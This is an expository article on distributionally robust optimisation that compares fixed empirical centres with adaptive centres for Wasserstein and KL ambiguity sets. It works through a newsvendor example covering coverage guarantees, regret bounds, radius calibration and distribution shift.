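# Choosing the Centre of a Distributionally Robust Ambiguity Set: Fixed and Adaptive Reference Distributions

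## Ambiguity sets, centres and radii

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of making decisions when the probabilities involved are themselves uncertain. The decision-maker draws up a set of probability distributions that might describe what is coming, the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in it. Write $x$ for the decision, $\xi$ for the uncertain quantity (demand, say, or a price) and $\ell(x,\xi)$ for the loss. The problem is then

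$$\min_{x}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

For a given decision, the inner maximum is the expected loss under the worst distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$. The outer minimum gives the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) places the method between two older ones. Stochastic optimisation assumes that the decision-maker knows the distribution, which amounts to an ambiguity set with a single member. Robust optimisation assumes that the decision-maker knows only which values are possible, so the set contains every distribution on those values. Most real problems fall between the two because the decision-maker has some data, but not enough to determine the distribution.

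A common way to express that middle position is a ball. The decision-maker takes one reference distribution $\hat P$, the centre, and admits every distribution within a distance $r$, the radius:

$$\mathcal{P}=\{Q : D(Q,\hat P)\le r\}.$$

Papers also call the centre the nominal distribution, the reference distribution or the anchor. According to the preprint *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026), the centre in classical work is typically the empirical distribution, which gives every recorded observation the same weight. Other centres are possible, and the choice of centre can matter more than the size of the ball.

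### The newsvendor

The standard small example is the newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before demand is known. Each unit left over costs 1 and each unit short costs 4. If the seller knew the distribution of demand, the best order would be its 0.8 quantile. An extra unit costs 1 if demand is at or below the current order, which has probability $F$, and saves 4 if demand is higher. Adding a unit therefore lowers the expected cost as long as $4(1-F)>F$, that is, until $F$ reaches 0.8.

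Suppose ten days of records show a demand of 80 on three days, 100 on six days and 120 on one. The empirical distribution puts probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on those values, and its 0.8 quantile is 100. Ordering 100 costs 20 on each day with demand 80 and 80 on the day with demand 120, an average of 14 per day. Ordering 120 would cost 24 on average, and ordering 80 would cost 64.

### From moments to balls

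The subject also began with the newsvendor problem. In 1958 Herbert Scarf looked for the order that does best in the worst case over all demand distributions with a given mean and variance, and Rahimian and Mehrotra call him "arguably the first" to take this approach. His set is defined only by the mean and variance and has no centre.

The shop's records have mean 96 and standard deviation 12. Under Scarf's criterion the best order is 105, which is 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, and its largest expected cost is 24. The distribution that attains this cost puts probability 0.8 on a demand of 90 and 0.2 on a demand of 120. It matches the mean and variance but gives no probability to 100, the demand on six of the ten days. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, point to this two-point worst case as a weakness of the moment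 approach, and cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which the resulting order performs poorly under more likely scenarios.

Moment sets nevertheless dominated for decades. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (2020) traces their use in inventory problems from Scarf's work, through a simpler proof by Gallego and Moon, to versions with several products and risk-averse sellers. The name "distributionally robust optimisation" comes from Delage and Ye, who worked with uncertain means and covariances in 2010.

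Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a set defined by moments keeps members that ample data would rule out. Balls around a reference distribution were the remedy. By their account, Pflug and Wozabal first studied balls based on the cost of moving probability, in a 2007 paper on portfolios. Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced balls based on divergences, which include the KL divergence, in 2013. In 2018, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, showed that broad classes of the transport-based problems reduce exactly to finite convex programs, which made them practical to solve.

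### Reweighting mass and moving it

Which distributions lie near the centre depends on the distance, and the two most common choices behave very differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities value by value. If the centre gives probability $p_i$ to value $i$ and a rival distribution gives it $q_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The Wasserstein distance measures transport. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand: the distance is the least average cost of reshaping one pile into the other, when carrying a unit of sand costs as much as the distance it travels. Formally,

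$$W(Q,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\,|\xi-\hat\xi|,$$

where $\gamma$ runs over all plans for carrying the mass of $\hat P$ to the places where $Q$ needs it.

A rival distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on demands of 80, 100 and 120 has a KL divergence of about 0.157 from the shop's records, so a KL ball of radius 0.16 contains it. Its Wasserstein distance from the records is 6, because a tenth of the mass moves from 80 to 100 and a fifth moves from 100 to 120. A second distribution differs from the records only in that the busy day brings a demand of 140 instead of 120. Its Wasserstein distance is only 2, because a tenth of the mass moves 20 units. Its KL divergence is infinite, because the centre gives no probability to 140, so no KL ball of finite radius around the records contains it. The same would be true if demand on the busy day were 121.

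A KL ball only reweights the values that its centre already contains, while a Wasserstein ball can also move mass to new ones. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, warn that confining the worst case to observed examples could hurt performance on new data. They mention work that uses a kernel estimator to smooth the data into a continuous density. Using such a density as the centre partly solves the problem, because the KL ball then includes distributions that give weight to unobserved values.

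A second weakness of KL is that it ignores how far apart two values are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with photographs, each represented by a histogram of its grey levels. The centre is a version of the true picture with less contrast. The true picture has a KL divergence of 5.05 from the centre, while a picture too dark to make out has a divergence of only 2.33. Any KL ball large enough to include the true picture therefore also includes the dark one. In Wasserstein distance, the true picture is closer to the centre, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one. Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence does not solve the problem. The swapped version allows some mass on new values, but Gao and Kleywegt note that the amount depends only on the radius, not on how extreme those values are.

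The effect on the shop's order is easy to work out.

| Ambiguity set | Best order | Largest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The ten recorded days alone | 100 | 14 |
| Wasserstein ball of radius 2, no upper limit on demand | 100 | 22 |
| Wasserstein ball of radius 6, demand between 80 and 120 | 112 | 26 |
| KL ball of radius 0.16 | about 111 | about 25.5 |
| Every distribution between 80 and 120 | 112 | 32 |

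In the second row, cost changes by at most 4 for each unit change in demand, so a ball of radius 2 can add at most 8 to the expected cost. If demand has no upper limit, the increase can get arbitrarily close to 8 for every possible order, because a small amount of probability mass can be moved very far upwards. The radius therefore adds the same 8 to the worst-case cost of every order and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the centre alone determines which order is best.

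That result depends on demand having no upper limit. If demand cannot exceed 120, any radius above 2 raises the order to 112, where overstocking on a slow day and running short on a busy day each cost 32.

### Centre, radius and ground cost

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero around the data gives the ordinary sample-average problem. A radius as large as the greatest distance between two possible values gives robust optimisation. The shop's demand lies between 80 and 120, so that distance is 40, but a radius of 12 is enough to reach the last row of the table.

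Defining a Wasserstein ball also requires choosing a ground cost, the penalty for moving a unit of mass from one value to another. The definition above uses the distance between the two values. Under it, moving a tenth of the mass 20 units and shifting every demand by 2 units both measure 2, so a ball of radius 2 contains both changes. A common alternative uses the squared distance and takes the square root of the total. The uniform shift still measures 2, but the rare large jump now measures about 6.3 and falls outside the ball. A seller who worries about occasional surges should prefer the plain distance, and one who expects a mild general drift could use the squared distance. The ground cost can also differ between upward and downward moves.

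These choices are easy to confuse because they all change which distributions the ball contains. Enlarging the radius adds distributions in every direction the ground cost allows, including directions where nobody expects problems, whereas moving the centre adds some distributions and removes others.

### Two reasons for having a ball

In *Nonlinear distributionally robust optimization*, Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024) mention two reasons people put a ball around their data. A decision tuned to one sample often does badly on another, which they call overfitting or the "optimizer's curse", and the distribution itself may vary over time.

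The first is sampling error. If the true chance of a 120-unit day were one in four, a ten-day record would still contain at most one such day about 24% of the time. The right order would then be 120, but the order based on the records would be 100. More data fixes this. Kuhn and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which the centre converges to the true distribution, the radius shrinks to zero and the problem becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation.

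No amount of old data solves the second problem. Suppose the shop has training data from the winter (the source distribution) and is making a decision for the summer (the target distribution). A thousand more winter days would let it estimate winter demand precisely but provide little information about summer demand. The radius now has to reflect the size of the change, as Şen and colleagues recommend for samples from a shifted distribution, and the shop cannot determine that size from the winter records alone.

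Suppose summer demand is exactly 20 units higher than in winter on every kind of day. A Wasserstein ball around the winter records needs a radius of 20 to contain the summer distribution. With no upper limit on demand, the largest expected cost rises from 14 to 94, and the order stays at 100. That order costs 64 a day in summer. Moving the centre up by 20 would give an order of 120 and an average cost of 14. But if the move were wrong and demand had stayed as it was in winter, the order of 120 would cost 24 a day instead of 14.

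### Fixed and adaptive centres

A fixed centre is set once by the decision-maker, usually at the empirical distribution of the training data, and does not change for deployment. An adaptive centre is learned or revised by the decision-maker from a model, context, other data or recent observations. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, draw a similar distinction for wireless systems. Adaptivity uses new observations to reduce uncertainty and then adjusts the design, while robustness tolerates the uncertainty with a design fixed in advance. In their example, an adaptive driver senses how thick the fog is and sets the fog lights to match, while a robust driver keeps to a low speed. A ball with an adaptive centre combines the two, since new information moves the ball and the radius is meant to cover whatever that information misses.

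The literature offers four main ways of adapting a centre.

- The shop can fit a probability model to its sales, such as a smooth demand curve, and use the model as the centre. Where several models are plausible, Şen and colleagues cite work by Shapiro and colleagues that puts a ball around each candidate and averages the worst-case losses, with weights that reflect how well each model fits the evidence.
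- It can use context, such as the weekday or the weather forecast, and give more weight to past days that resemble tomorrow.
- It can borrow from another data source, for instance a second branch that has already been through a summer. Şen and colleagues give the case of a small community hospital that supplements its few local records with data from a large academic centre whose patients differ from its own.
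- It can follow recent observations. Keehan and colleagues, in work that the same preprint describes, centre a Wasserstein ball at a weighted version of the data in which older samples count for less.

A single centre may use several of these kinds of information. Their effect also depends on the choice of distance. Reweighting past days by context or age leaves the centre on demand values that the shop has already seen, so no distribution in a KL ball around it gives a demand of 140 any probability. A centre based on a fitted demand curve can give that value some probability.

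Some of the early theory fixed the centre at the empirical distribution, including the convex reformulations by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn and by Zhao and Guan. But Gao and Kleywegt proved their duality theorem for a Wasserstein ball around any probability distribution. The theorem turns the inner maximum over distributions into a minimum over a single number.

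## What a worst-case guarantee requires of the centre

Gao and Kleywegt's theorem lets the shop compute the worst-case cost around any centre. Papers call the optimal worst-case cost the certificate because it serves as an upper bound on the expected cost in deployment, though whether the bound holds depends on where the ball lies.

### Any centre works if the ball contains the target

Write $P$ for the target distribution, $\hat P$ for the centre, $r$ for the radius, $\hat x$ for the decision that solves the robust problem and $\hat J$ for the certificate. Suppose the ball contains $P$. Then $P$ is one of the distributions over which the inner maximum runs, so the expected cost of $\hat x$ under $P$ cannot exceed its largest expected cost over the ball. That largest cost is the certificate:

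$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\hat x,\xi)]\;\le\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\hat x,\xi)]\;=\;\hat J.$$

The proof makes no use of where $\hat P$ came from. It could be the empirical distribution, a fitted curve or a guess.

In practice the centre depends on data that could have turned out differently, so coverage (the event that the ball contains the target) has a probability. If the ball contains $P$ for 95% of the data sets the shop might have drawn, the certificate is valid with probability at least 95%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) proved this for a ball around the empirical distribution in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the preprint of their 2018 article. Their proof uses the empirical distribution only to choose a large enough radius, from a known bound on its distance from the true distribution. Guo (2026), in *Learning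 the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, a preprint from August, states the theorem for any centre, with the same two-line proof.

A shop that replaces the empirical distribution with a forecast can therefore still use the theorem but not the ready-made radius, so it has to show in another way that the new ball covers the target. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (a 2026 preprint) distinguishes a constant radius that expresses the user's confidence in the estimate from a radius determined by the coverage condition. The first kind carries a guarantee only if that confidence is justified.

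Coverage also makes the inequality hold for every decision $x$ at once, so the shop can compare a thousand orders on the same data and choose the best without weakening the bound.

### Being closer on average is not enough

If a learned centre is closer to the target than the empirical distribution is, a smaller ball should be enough. Guo proves this under the strict condition that the learned centre is at least as close to the target as the empirical distribution is *for every possible data set*. Whenever the empirical ball contains the target, a learned ball of the same radius then contains it too, so the smallest radius with 95% coverage is no larger for the learned centre.

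A smaller average distance from the target is not enough to meet that condition. Suppose the empirical distribution is always at distance 8 from the target, while a forecast is at distance 2 for 90% of data sets and at distance 30 for the other 10%. The forecast's average distance is only 4.8, but it needs a radius of 30 for 95% coverage, while the empirical distribution needs a radius of 8.

Guo gives two weaker versions that apply more often. If the learned centre is closer to the true distribution than the empirical centre with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the empirical ball's 95% radius can still be used around the learned centre, but the confidence falls by up to $\alpha$, which in the example leaves at least 85%. If the learned centre is never more than $\Delta$ further away than the empirical one, a radius $\Delta$ larger is enough to keep the 95% confidence. Both conditions depend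 on the bad cases, so they can't be checked from an average forecast error.

### What the radius adds to a piecewise-linear loss

The newsvendor's loss is piecewise linear in demand. It falls by 1 for each extra unit of demand while stock remains, and rises by 4 for each unit after that. For piecewise linear losses, the worst case over a type-1 Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance that probability mass moves, has a simple form when the uncertain quantity is unbounded.

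Let $L$ be the steepest slope, which is 4 here. Moving probability mass an average distance of $r$ can raise the expected loss by at most $Lr$. To see that the increase can come arbitrarily close to $Lr$, take a small fraction $\delta$ of the mass and move it a distance $r/\delta$ in the steep direction. The average distance is still $r$. Some of the journey may fall on a flatter piece of the loss, but that shortfall affects only the fraction $\delta$ and vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks. Hence

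$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,\xi)]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(x,\xi)]+rL.$$

The formula has a supremum because there may be no distribution that attains the value. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which distributions approach the supremum by placing ever less probability on ever more extreme values. Guo derives the formula for any discrete centre, whether or not its points have equal weights.

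For the newsvendor, $L$ is 4 whatever the order, so the radius never affected the shop's order when demand had no upper limit. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) also observes that, with an empirical centre, the robust order equals the ordinary one. For $n$ recorded days, that order is the $\lceil 0.8n\rceil$-th smallest demand, which for the shop's ten days is the eighth smallest, 100. In other problems the slope depends on the decision. For instance, the slope of a portfolio's loss grows with the holdings, so a larger radius can change the portfolio.

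However, letting demand take any real value can produce absurd cases. In the newsvendor example of *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025), demand can be negative, which means customers bring in newspapers and the seller buys them at the selling price.

### A shop whose demand has moved

In a continuous version of the example, the shop's demand is normal with standard deviation 20. The mean is 100 in winter, when the shop collects its training data, and 120 in summer, when it uses the decision. The costs stay the same.

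The 0.8 quantile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the summer order with the lowest expected cost is about 137, and that cost is about 28. If winter demand continued, the best order would be about 117, with the same expected cost.

Suppose first that the shop keeps the winter distribution as a fixed centre and has enough winter data to know it exactly. As with the ten recorded days, a ball of radius 20 is just large enough to contain a distribution in which all demand is 20 higher. This gives a valid certificate of $28+4\times20=108$. But the shop orders 117, as it would with a radius of 0 or 200, and that order costs about 45 a day in summer. The regret, the excess over the lowest attainable cost, is about 17 a day.

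Suppose instead that the shop has seen 25 summer periods, knows that the standard deviation is still 20, and centres the ball on a normal distribution with their sample mean. The sample mean has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{25}=4$. Since the centre and the target differ only in their means, the distance between them is the error in the mean, which is below $1.96\times4\approx7.8$ for 95% of samples. The certificate is $28+4\times7.8$, or about 59. The order averages 137, and its expected summer cost, averaged over samples, is about 28.6. Even when the estimated mean is 7.8 too low, its expected cost is only about 30.4.

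The two balls are not fully comparable because their guarantees rest on different assumptions. The fixed ball is certain to contain the summer distribution, but only if someone already knows from a source other than the winter records that demand will rise by no more than 20. The updated ball needs no prior limit on the shift, but it needs summer data and a correct assumption about the shape of demand, and it fails to contain the summer distribution for one sample in twenty. With only four summer periods, its 95% radius is 19.6, already below the fixed ball's 20, and the order costs about 31 on average.

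At any radius, a winter centre and a summer centre have the same certificate, $28+4r$, because the shop can raise its order along with the centre. The fall in the certificate from 108 to 59 therefore comes entirely from the smaller radius. The saving of about 17 a day comes entirely from the new centre.

A centre with the right mean can still be far from the true distribution. A point forecast of exactly 120, used as a centre with no spread, is about 16 away from the summer distribution. A ball of radius 16 around it gives a valid certificate of about 64, but the resulting order is 120, which costs about 40.

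### Bounds on regret and on the effect of moving the centre

Guo also bounds the regret for any loss whose slope never exceeds $L$. Write $e$ for the centre error and $x^*$ for the decision that is best under the target. When the ball contains the target,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\hat x,\xi)]\;\le\;\hat J\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x^*,\xi)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x^*,\xi)]+L(r+e).$$

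The first inequality follows from coverage. The second holds because $\hat x$ has the lowest worst-case cost. For the third, every distribution in the ball is within $r$ of the centre, and the centre is within $e$ of the target. By the triangle inequality, each distribution is within $r+e$ of the target, so the expected value of a loss with slope at most $L$ differs by at most $L(r+e)$ between the two. The regret is therefore at most $L(r+e)$.

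For the shop's fixed centre, the bound is $4(20+20)=160$, while the true regret is 17. For the updated centre, the bound is at most 63 and the true regret is at most about 2.4 when the ball contains the target. The bounds are loose because they allow for any error of a given size, including errors far more damaging than a uniform shift. They are more useful for showing how regret shrinks as the centre and radius improve than for predicting its size.

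This bound does not apply when the ball misses the target. Guo allows for that case with a bound on average regret, which is $2L$ times the average radius plus the probability of a miss times the largest regret of any available decision. Even a small chance of a miss can therefore matter a great deal if some decisions have very large regret.

By a related stability theorem, moving the centre by a distance $d$ while keeping the radius fixed changes the certificate by at most $Ld$. This is because a ball of radius $r$ around the old centre fits inside a ball of radius $r+d$ around the new one, and enlarging the radius by $d$ raises the worst-case cost by at most $Ld$. A small error in computing the centre therefore has a limited effect on the certificate. The theorem does not limit how far the *decision* moves. In the shop example, moving the centre by 20 does not change the certificate but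 moves the order by 20.

The triangle inequality also gives a sufficient radius when the centre is approximated. Solvers often replace a smooth centre with a few scenarios, and the guarantee applies to the centre the solver uses. Suppose the shop replaces its estimated normal curve with five equally likely demands, placed at the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles. This five-point distribution is about 4.5 away from the curve. Guo shows that the total error is at most the sum of the estimation and approximation errors, so a radius of $7.8+4.5=12.3$ is enough to keep the coverage at 95%.

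### The same shift under other distances

That the radius leaves the order alone is a property of the type-1 distance and does not hold for Wasserstein balls in general. Under the type-2 distance, the one based on squared distances, the summer shift still measures 20, but the calculation changes. Gao and Kleywegt show that the worst-case cost of an order $x$ is then

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^2+\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\hat P}\,\sup_{\xi}\big[\ell(x,\xi)-\lambda(\xi-\zeta)^2\big]\Big\},$$

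where $\lambda$ acts as a price on moving mass. At that price, moving demand down can add $1/(4\lambda)$ to the cost of leftover stock, and moving it up can add $4/\lambda$ to the cost of a shortage. Shortages have become dearer by $15/(4\lambda)$, and the best response is to order $3/(4\lambda)$ more. The total cost comes to $28+1/\lambda+\lambda r^2$, which is lowest at $\lambda=1/r$. The shop therefore orders $0.75r$ above the ordinary order and has a certificate of $28+2r$. The same two factors appear in Scarf's solution, with the standard deviation in place of the radius.

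With a radius of 20 around the winter distribution, the order rises to about 132, 5 short of the best summer order. The 2025 *Comparative Analysis* reports a similar effect for a seller with a single observation: at some radius, the average type-2 order, unlike the type-1 order, comes close to the optimum and earns consistently high revenue.

The KL divergence behaves differently again. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals the squared difference in means divided by $2\sigma^2$. The summer shift has divergence $20^2/(2\times20^2)=0.5$, so a KL ball of radius 0.5 around the winter distribution just contains the summer one. The two-line coverage proof applies without change, because it uses only the fact that the target is in the set. The worst-case cost of an order is now

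$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell(x,\xi)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The exponential gives extra weight to days when the order does badly, and the amount depends on the radius. A numerical solution gives an order of about 127 at radius 0.5, compared with 117 at radius zero.

| Distance | Centre | Radius | Order | Certificate | Expected summer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
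| Type-1 Wasserstein | Winter | 20 | 117 | 108 | 45 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein | 25 summer periods | 7.8 | 137 | 59 | 28.6 |
| Type-2 Wasserstein | Winter | 20 | 132 | 68 | 28.9 |
| Type-2 Wasserstein | 25 summer periods | 7.8 | 143 | 44 | 29.5 |
| KL | Winter | 0.5 | 127 | 56 | 32 |
| KL | 25 summer periods | 0.077 | 141 | 38 | 29 |

For the updated centres, the orders and costs are averages over possible samples. Updating the centre lowers the certificate under all three distances, but under the type-2 distance it slightly raises the actual cost, because the estimated centre is already close to the target and the radius adds stock that the shop does not need.

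The certificates in the type-2 and KL rows are lower because those balls exclude more distributions. The type-1 ball of radius 20 contains a distribution in which one winter day in a hundred brings 2,000 extra customers. That distribution is at a type-2 distance of 200 from the winter distribution, far outside the type-2 ball, and the KL ball excludes it too. A seller who considers such days possible should not choose a distance just because its certificate is lower.

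KL also does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The shifts from 100 to 110 and from 110 to 120 each have divergence 0.125, which adds up to 0.25, but the shift from 100 to 120 has divergence 0.5. So if a shop knows that its centre is within 0.125 of a model and that the model is within 0.125 of the target, it cannot conclude that a radius of 0.25 covers the target. Guo's regret and stability bounds and the rule for adding scenario errors rely on the triangle inequality, so they do not carry over to KL as they stand.

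Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a KL ball around the empirical distribution of recorded demands never contains a continuous target distribution, so the calculation above also needs a smooth centre.

### A certificate can hold without coverage

Coverage guarantees a valid certificate, but a certificate can also be valid when the ball does not contain the target distribution. For example, a ball of type-1 radius 5 around the winter centre excludes the summer distribution, which is 20 away. The certificate is $28+4\times5=48$, and the order of 117 costs 45 in summer, so the bound still holds.

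The certificate holds because a uniform shift does much less damage than the worst case of the same size. In the worst case, all the movement adds to shortages, at a cost of 4 per unit. When demand rises every day, many of the extra sales come from stock that would otherwise have been left over, and each saves 1. With a radius of 20, the certificate of 108 would remain valid until summer demand was about 43 above winter demand, more than twice the shift that the ball covers.

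The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that coverage is sufficient but not necessary for the finite-sample guarantee. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn list this as one reason the theoretical radius is too cautious in practice. Guo accordingly defines two radii: the smallest that covers the target with a given probability, and the smallest that makes the certificate valid with that probability. The second is never larger than the first and can be far smaller. For the centre based on 25 summer periods, coverage needs a radius of 7.8, but a radius of 0.6 makes the certificate valid for at least 95% of samples. Using the smaller radius lowers the certificate from 59 to about 30.4.

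The smaller radius is less general, because 0.6 depends on this shop's costs and on the assumption that only the mean can be wrong. If one winter day in a hundred brought 2,000 extra customers, that distribution would also be at distance 20, but the order of 117 would cost about 107 a day and the certificate of 48 would be badly wrong. A radius fitted to the certificate has to be recalculated whenever the costs or the available decisions change, while one that covers the target remains valid for every loss and every decision.

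### Choosing the centre and the radius from the same data

The 95% in these examples assumes that the shop chose its method before looking at the data. Suppose it has 20 separate blocks of 25 summer periods and, to be cautious, centres the ball on the block with the highest mean. A radius of 7.8 gives 95% coverage for any one block chosen in advance. But each block's mean has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the true mean by more than 7.8, so the highest of the 20 means is within 7.8 of the true mean only about 60% of the time ($0.975^{20}\approx0.60$). The theorem still holds, but the shop has applied a radius meant for a block chosen in advance to one chosen for its high mean.

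Measuring the centre's error on the data that produced the centre is even worse. A fitted normal curve has the same mean as the 25 periods it was fitted to, so the measured error in the mean is zero, though the standard error is 4. An empirical centre is at distance zero from its own sample. If a shop used that distance as its radius, the ball would contain only the centre, which would almost certainly not be the target.

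The radius in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's theorem comes from a formula that does not depend on the observed sample. Because that radius is too large in practice, they recommend choosing one by bootstrapping (drawing repeated samples from the data) or cross-validation (testing on parts of the data held back). These common methods may work well, but the theorem's guarantee does not automatically apply to a radius chosen this way.

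Guo's remedy is split conformal calibration, which holds out some of the data. It needs many similar tasks, such as many shops that each choose a centre. The analyst fits a rule for predicting the radius on one group of tasks. On a separate group of $T$ tasks, the analyst records how much the true centre error exceeds the prediction and ranks these differences from smallest to largest. The difference in position $\lceil 0.95(T+1)\rceil$ is then added to the prediction for the next task. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that their order carries no information, its difference is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the resulting radius covers the target with probability at least 95%. With fewer than 19 calibration tasks, the required position does not exist and the radius is infinite.

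The method requires the tasks to be exchangeable. Winter tasks are not exchangeable with summer ones, and Guo warns that cutting a time series into separate pieces does not make the pieces exchangeable. The method also requires the true centre error in each calibration task, which an ordinary shop never observes because it never sees the target distribution. Simulations with known distributions can supply this error. Otherwise the analyst needs a substitute that is rarely too small, and any chance that the substitute understates the error must be subtracted from the 95%.

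## The training data as a fixed centre

A shop that centres the ball on its own records needs no calibration tasks, because statisticians have bounded the distance between a sample's empirical distribution and the distribution that produced it. These bounds hold for any source distribution with light enough tails. A fitted model can also have an error bound, but only if the model's assumptions hold.

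The empirical distribution is also the simplest default, since it requires no choice of model. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) points out that when the uncertain quantity has finitely many possible values and the samples are independent, the recorded frequencies contain all the useful information in the sample. The frequencies omit only the order of the days, which matters if demand is drifting. For piecewise linear losses and the usual ground costs, the worst case is also easy to compute, since Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce it to a linear program.

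### The radius and the number of dimensions

Write $N$ for the number of samples and $m$ for the number of uncertain quantities, such as the demands for $m$ products. As Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, summarise the theory, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn combined their method with a concentration bound by Fournier and Guillin and obtained a valid radius of order

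$$r_N\propto N^{-1/\max(m,2)}.$$

Halving the radius therefore takes $2^{\max(m,2)}$ times as much data, which is 4 times as much for two products (slightly more, because a logarithmic factor appears at exactly $m=2$) and 1,024 times as much for ten. A shop with 100 days of records would need about 400 days for two products and 102,400 days, or about 280 years, for ten.

Turning the empirical distribution into a continuous one means moving probability mass from the recorded points into the gaps between them. In an $m$-dimensional cube, $N$ points leave gaps about $N^{-1/m}$ wide, so halving the gaps takes $2^m$ times as many points. With a single product ($m = 1$), the gaps shrink quickly, and the remaining discrepancy comes from random variation in how many records fall in each region, which shrinks only as $N^{-1/2}$.

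Raising the confidence level increases the radius only slightly by comparison. The radius depends on the permitted failure probability $\beta$ through $\log(1/\beta)/N$, so cutting $\beta$ from 5% to 0.25% increases it no more than losing half the data would. With ten products, the increase is at most about 7%.

Later work places weaker requirements on the ball, so the rate at which its radius shrinks no longer depends on the dimension. Li and colleagues cite Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, who show that a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ is enough for linear models. They also cite Blanchet and colleagues, who require only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best decision as the true one. At the $N^{-1/2}$ rate, four times the data halves the radius in any dimension. But these radii are valid only for the losses and decisions for which they were derived.

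### KL balls around a sample

A KL ball around a finite sample can't contain a continuous distribution, because it only reweights the recorded values. The swapped version, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)$, also fails because it is infinite if $Q$ gives no probability to some recorded value, and a continuous $Q$ gives none to any single value. More data does not solve either problem. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, therefore avoids that divergence when defining his measure for samples from continuous populations.

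If demand is continuous, coverage therefore has probability zero, and any guarantee must hold without it. Suppose the shop has fixed its order at 100. The bound is at least the true expected cost of that order if the ball contains a reweighting of the records whose average cost is at least as high. Owen's empirical likelihood theorem of 1988 gives the radius this requires. For large samples, a ball of radius $1.35/N$ in the swapped divergence gives an upper bound that holds about 95% of the time.

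With a hundred days of records in the same proportions as the original ten, the radius is 0.0135 and the bound is about 18, compared with an average recorded cost of 14. If the shop uses the same records to choose its order, the bound has to hold for all orders at once. Van Parys and colleagues report that Lam used Owen's theorem and a suitably scaled radius to prove such a result.

Van Parys and colleagues prove a stronger result when there are finitely many possible values. They define disappointment as the event that the true expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds the predicted cost. They require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$, whatever the true distribution, and then look for the lowest predictions that any method of turning data into predictions can give under this requirement. The unique solution is to predict the worst-case expected cost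 over all $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)\le r$.

The reason is that, by Sanov's theorem, if the true distribution is $P$, the empirical distribution lands near another distribution $P'$ with probability of about $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(P',P)}$. When $\mathrm{KL}(P',P)\le r$, the ball around $P'$ contains $P$, so the prediction is high enough. Disappointment therefore occurs only when the sample's divergence exceeds $r$, and the probability of such samples falls at the required rate. A method that predicted less at some $P'$ would predict too little for some $P$ within $r$ of it, and samples near $P'$ would then lead to disappointment too often.

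In this theory the radius is the chosen decay rate, so it does not shrink as data accumulate. At $r=0.05$, every 14 further days eventually halve the probability of disappointment. But the predicted cost of ordering 100 stays about 9 above the recorded average of 14, however many days of data the shop collects in the same proportions. Kuhn and colleagues note that the estimate is therefore not consistent, meaning that it does not converge to the true optimal cost. Lam's radius shrinks as the sample grows, but its confidence level stays fixed, at 95% for example, instead of approaching 100%.

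### More data does not cover a shift

These results all concern the distribution that produced the records. If demand at deployment follows a different distribution, the ball will eventually exclude that distribution as the data grows.

Suppose a shop with two products has a valid radius of 10 after 100 days, and the target distribution is at distance 6 from the source. The ball may well contain the target at that point. By the rate above, the radius falls to 5 after 400 days and 2.5 after 1,600. For at least 95% of samples, the centre after 1,600 days is within 2.5 of the source, so every distribution in the ball is within 5 of the source and the target lies outside the ball.

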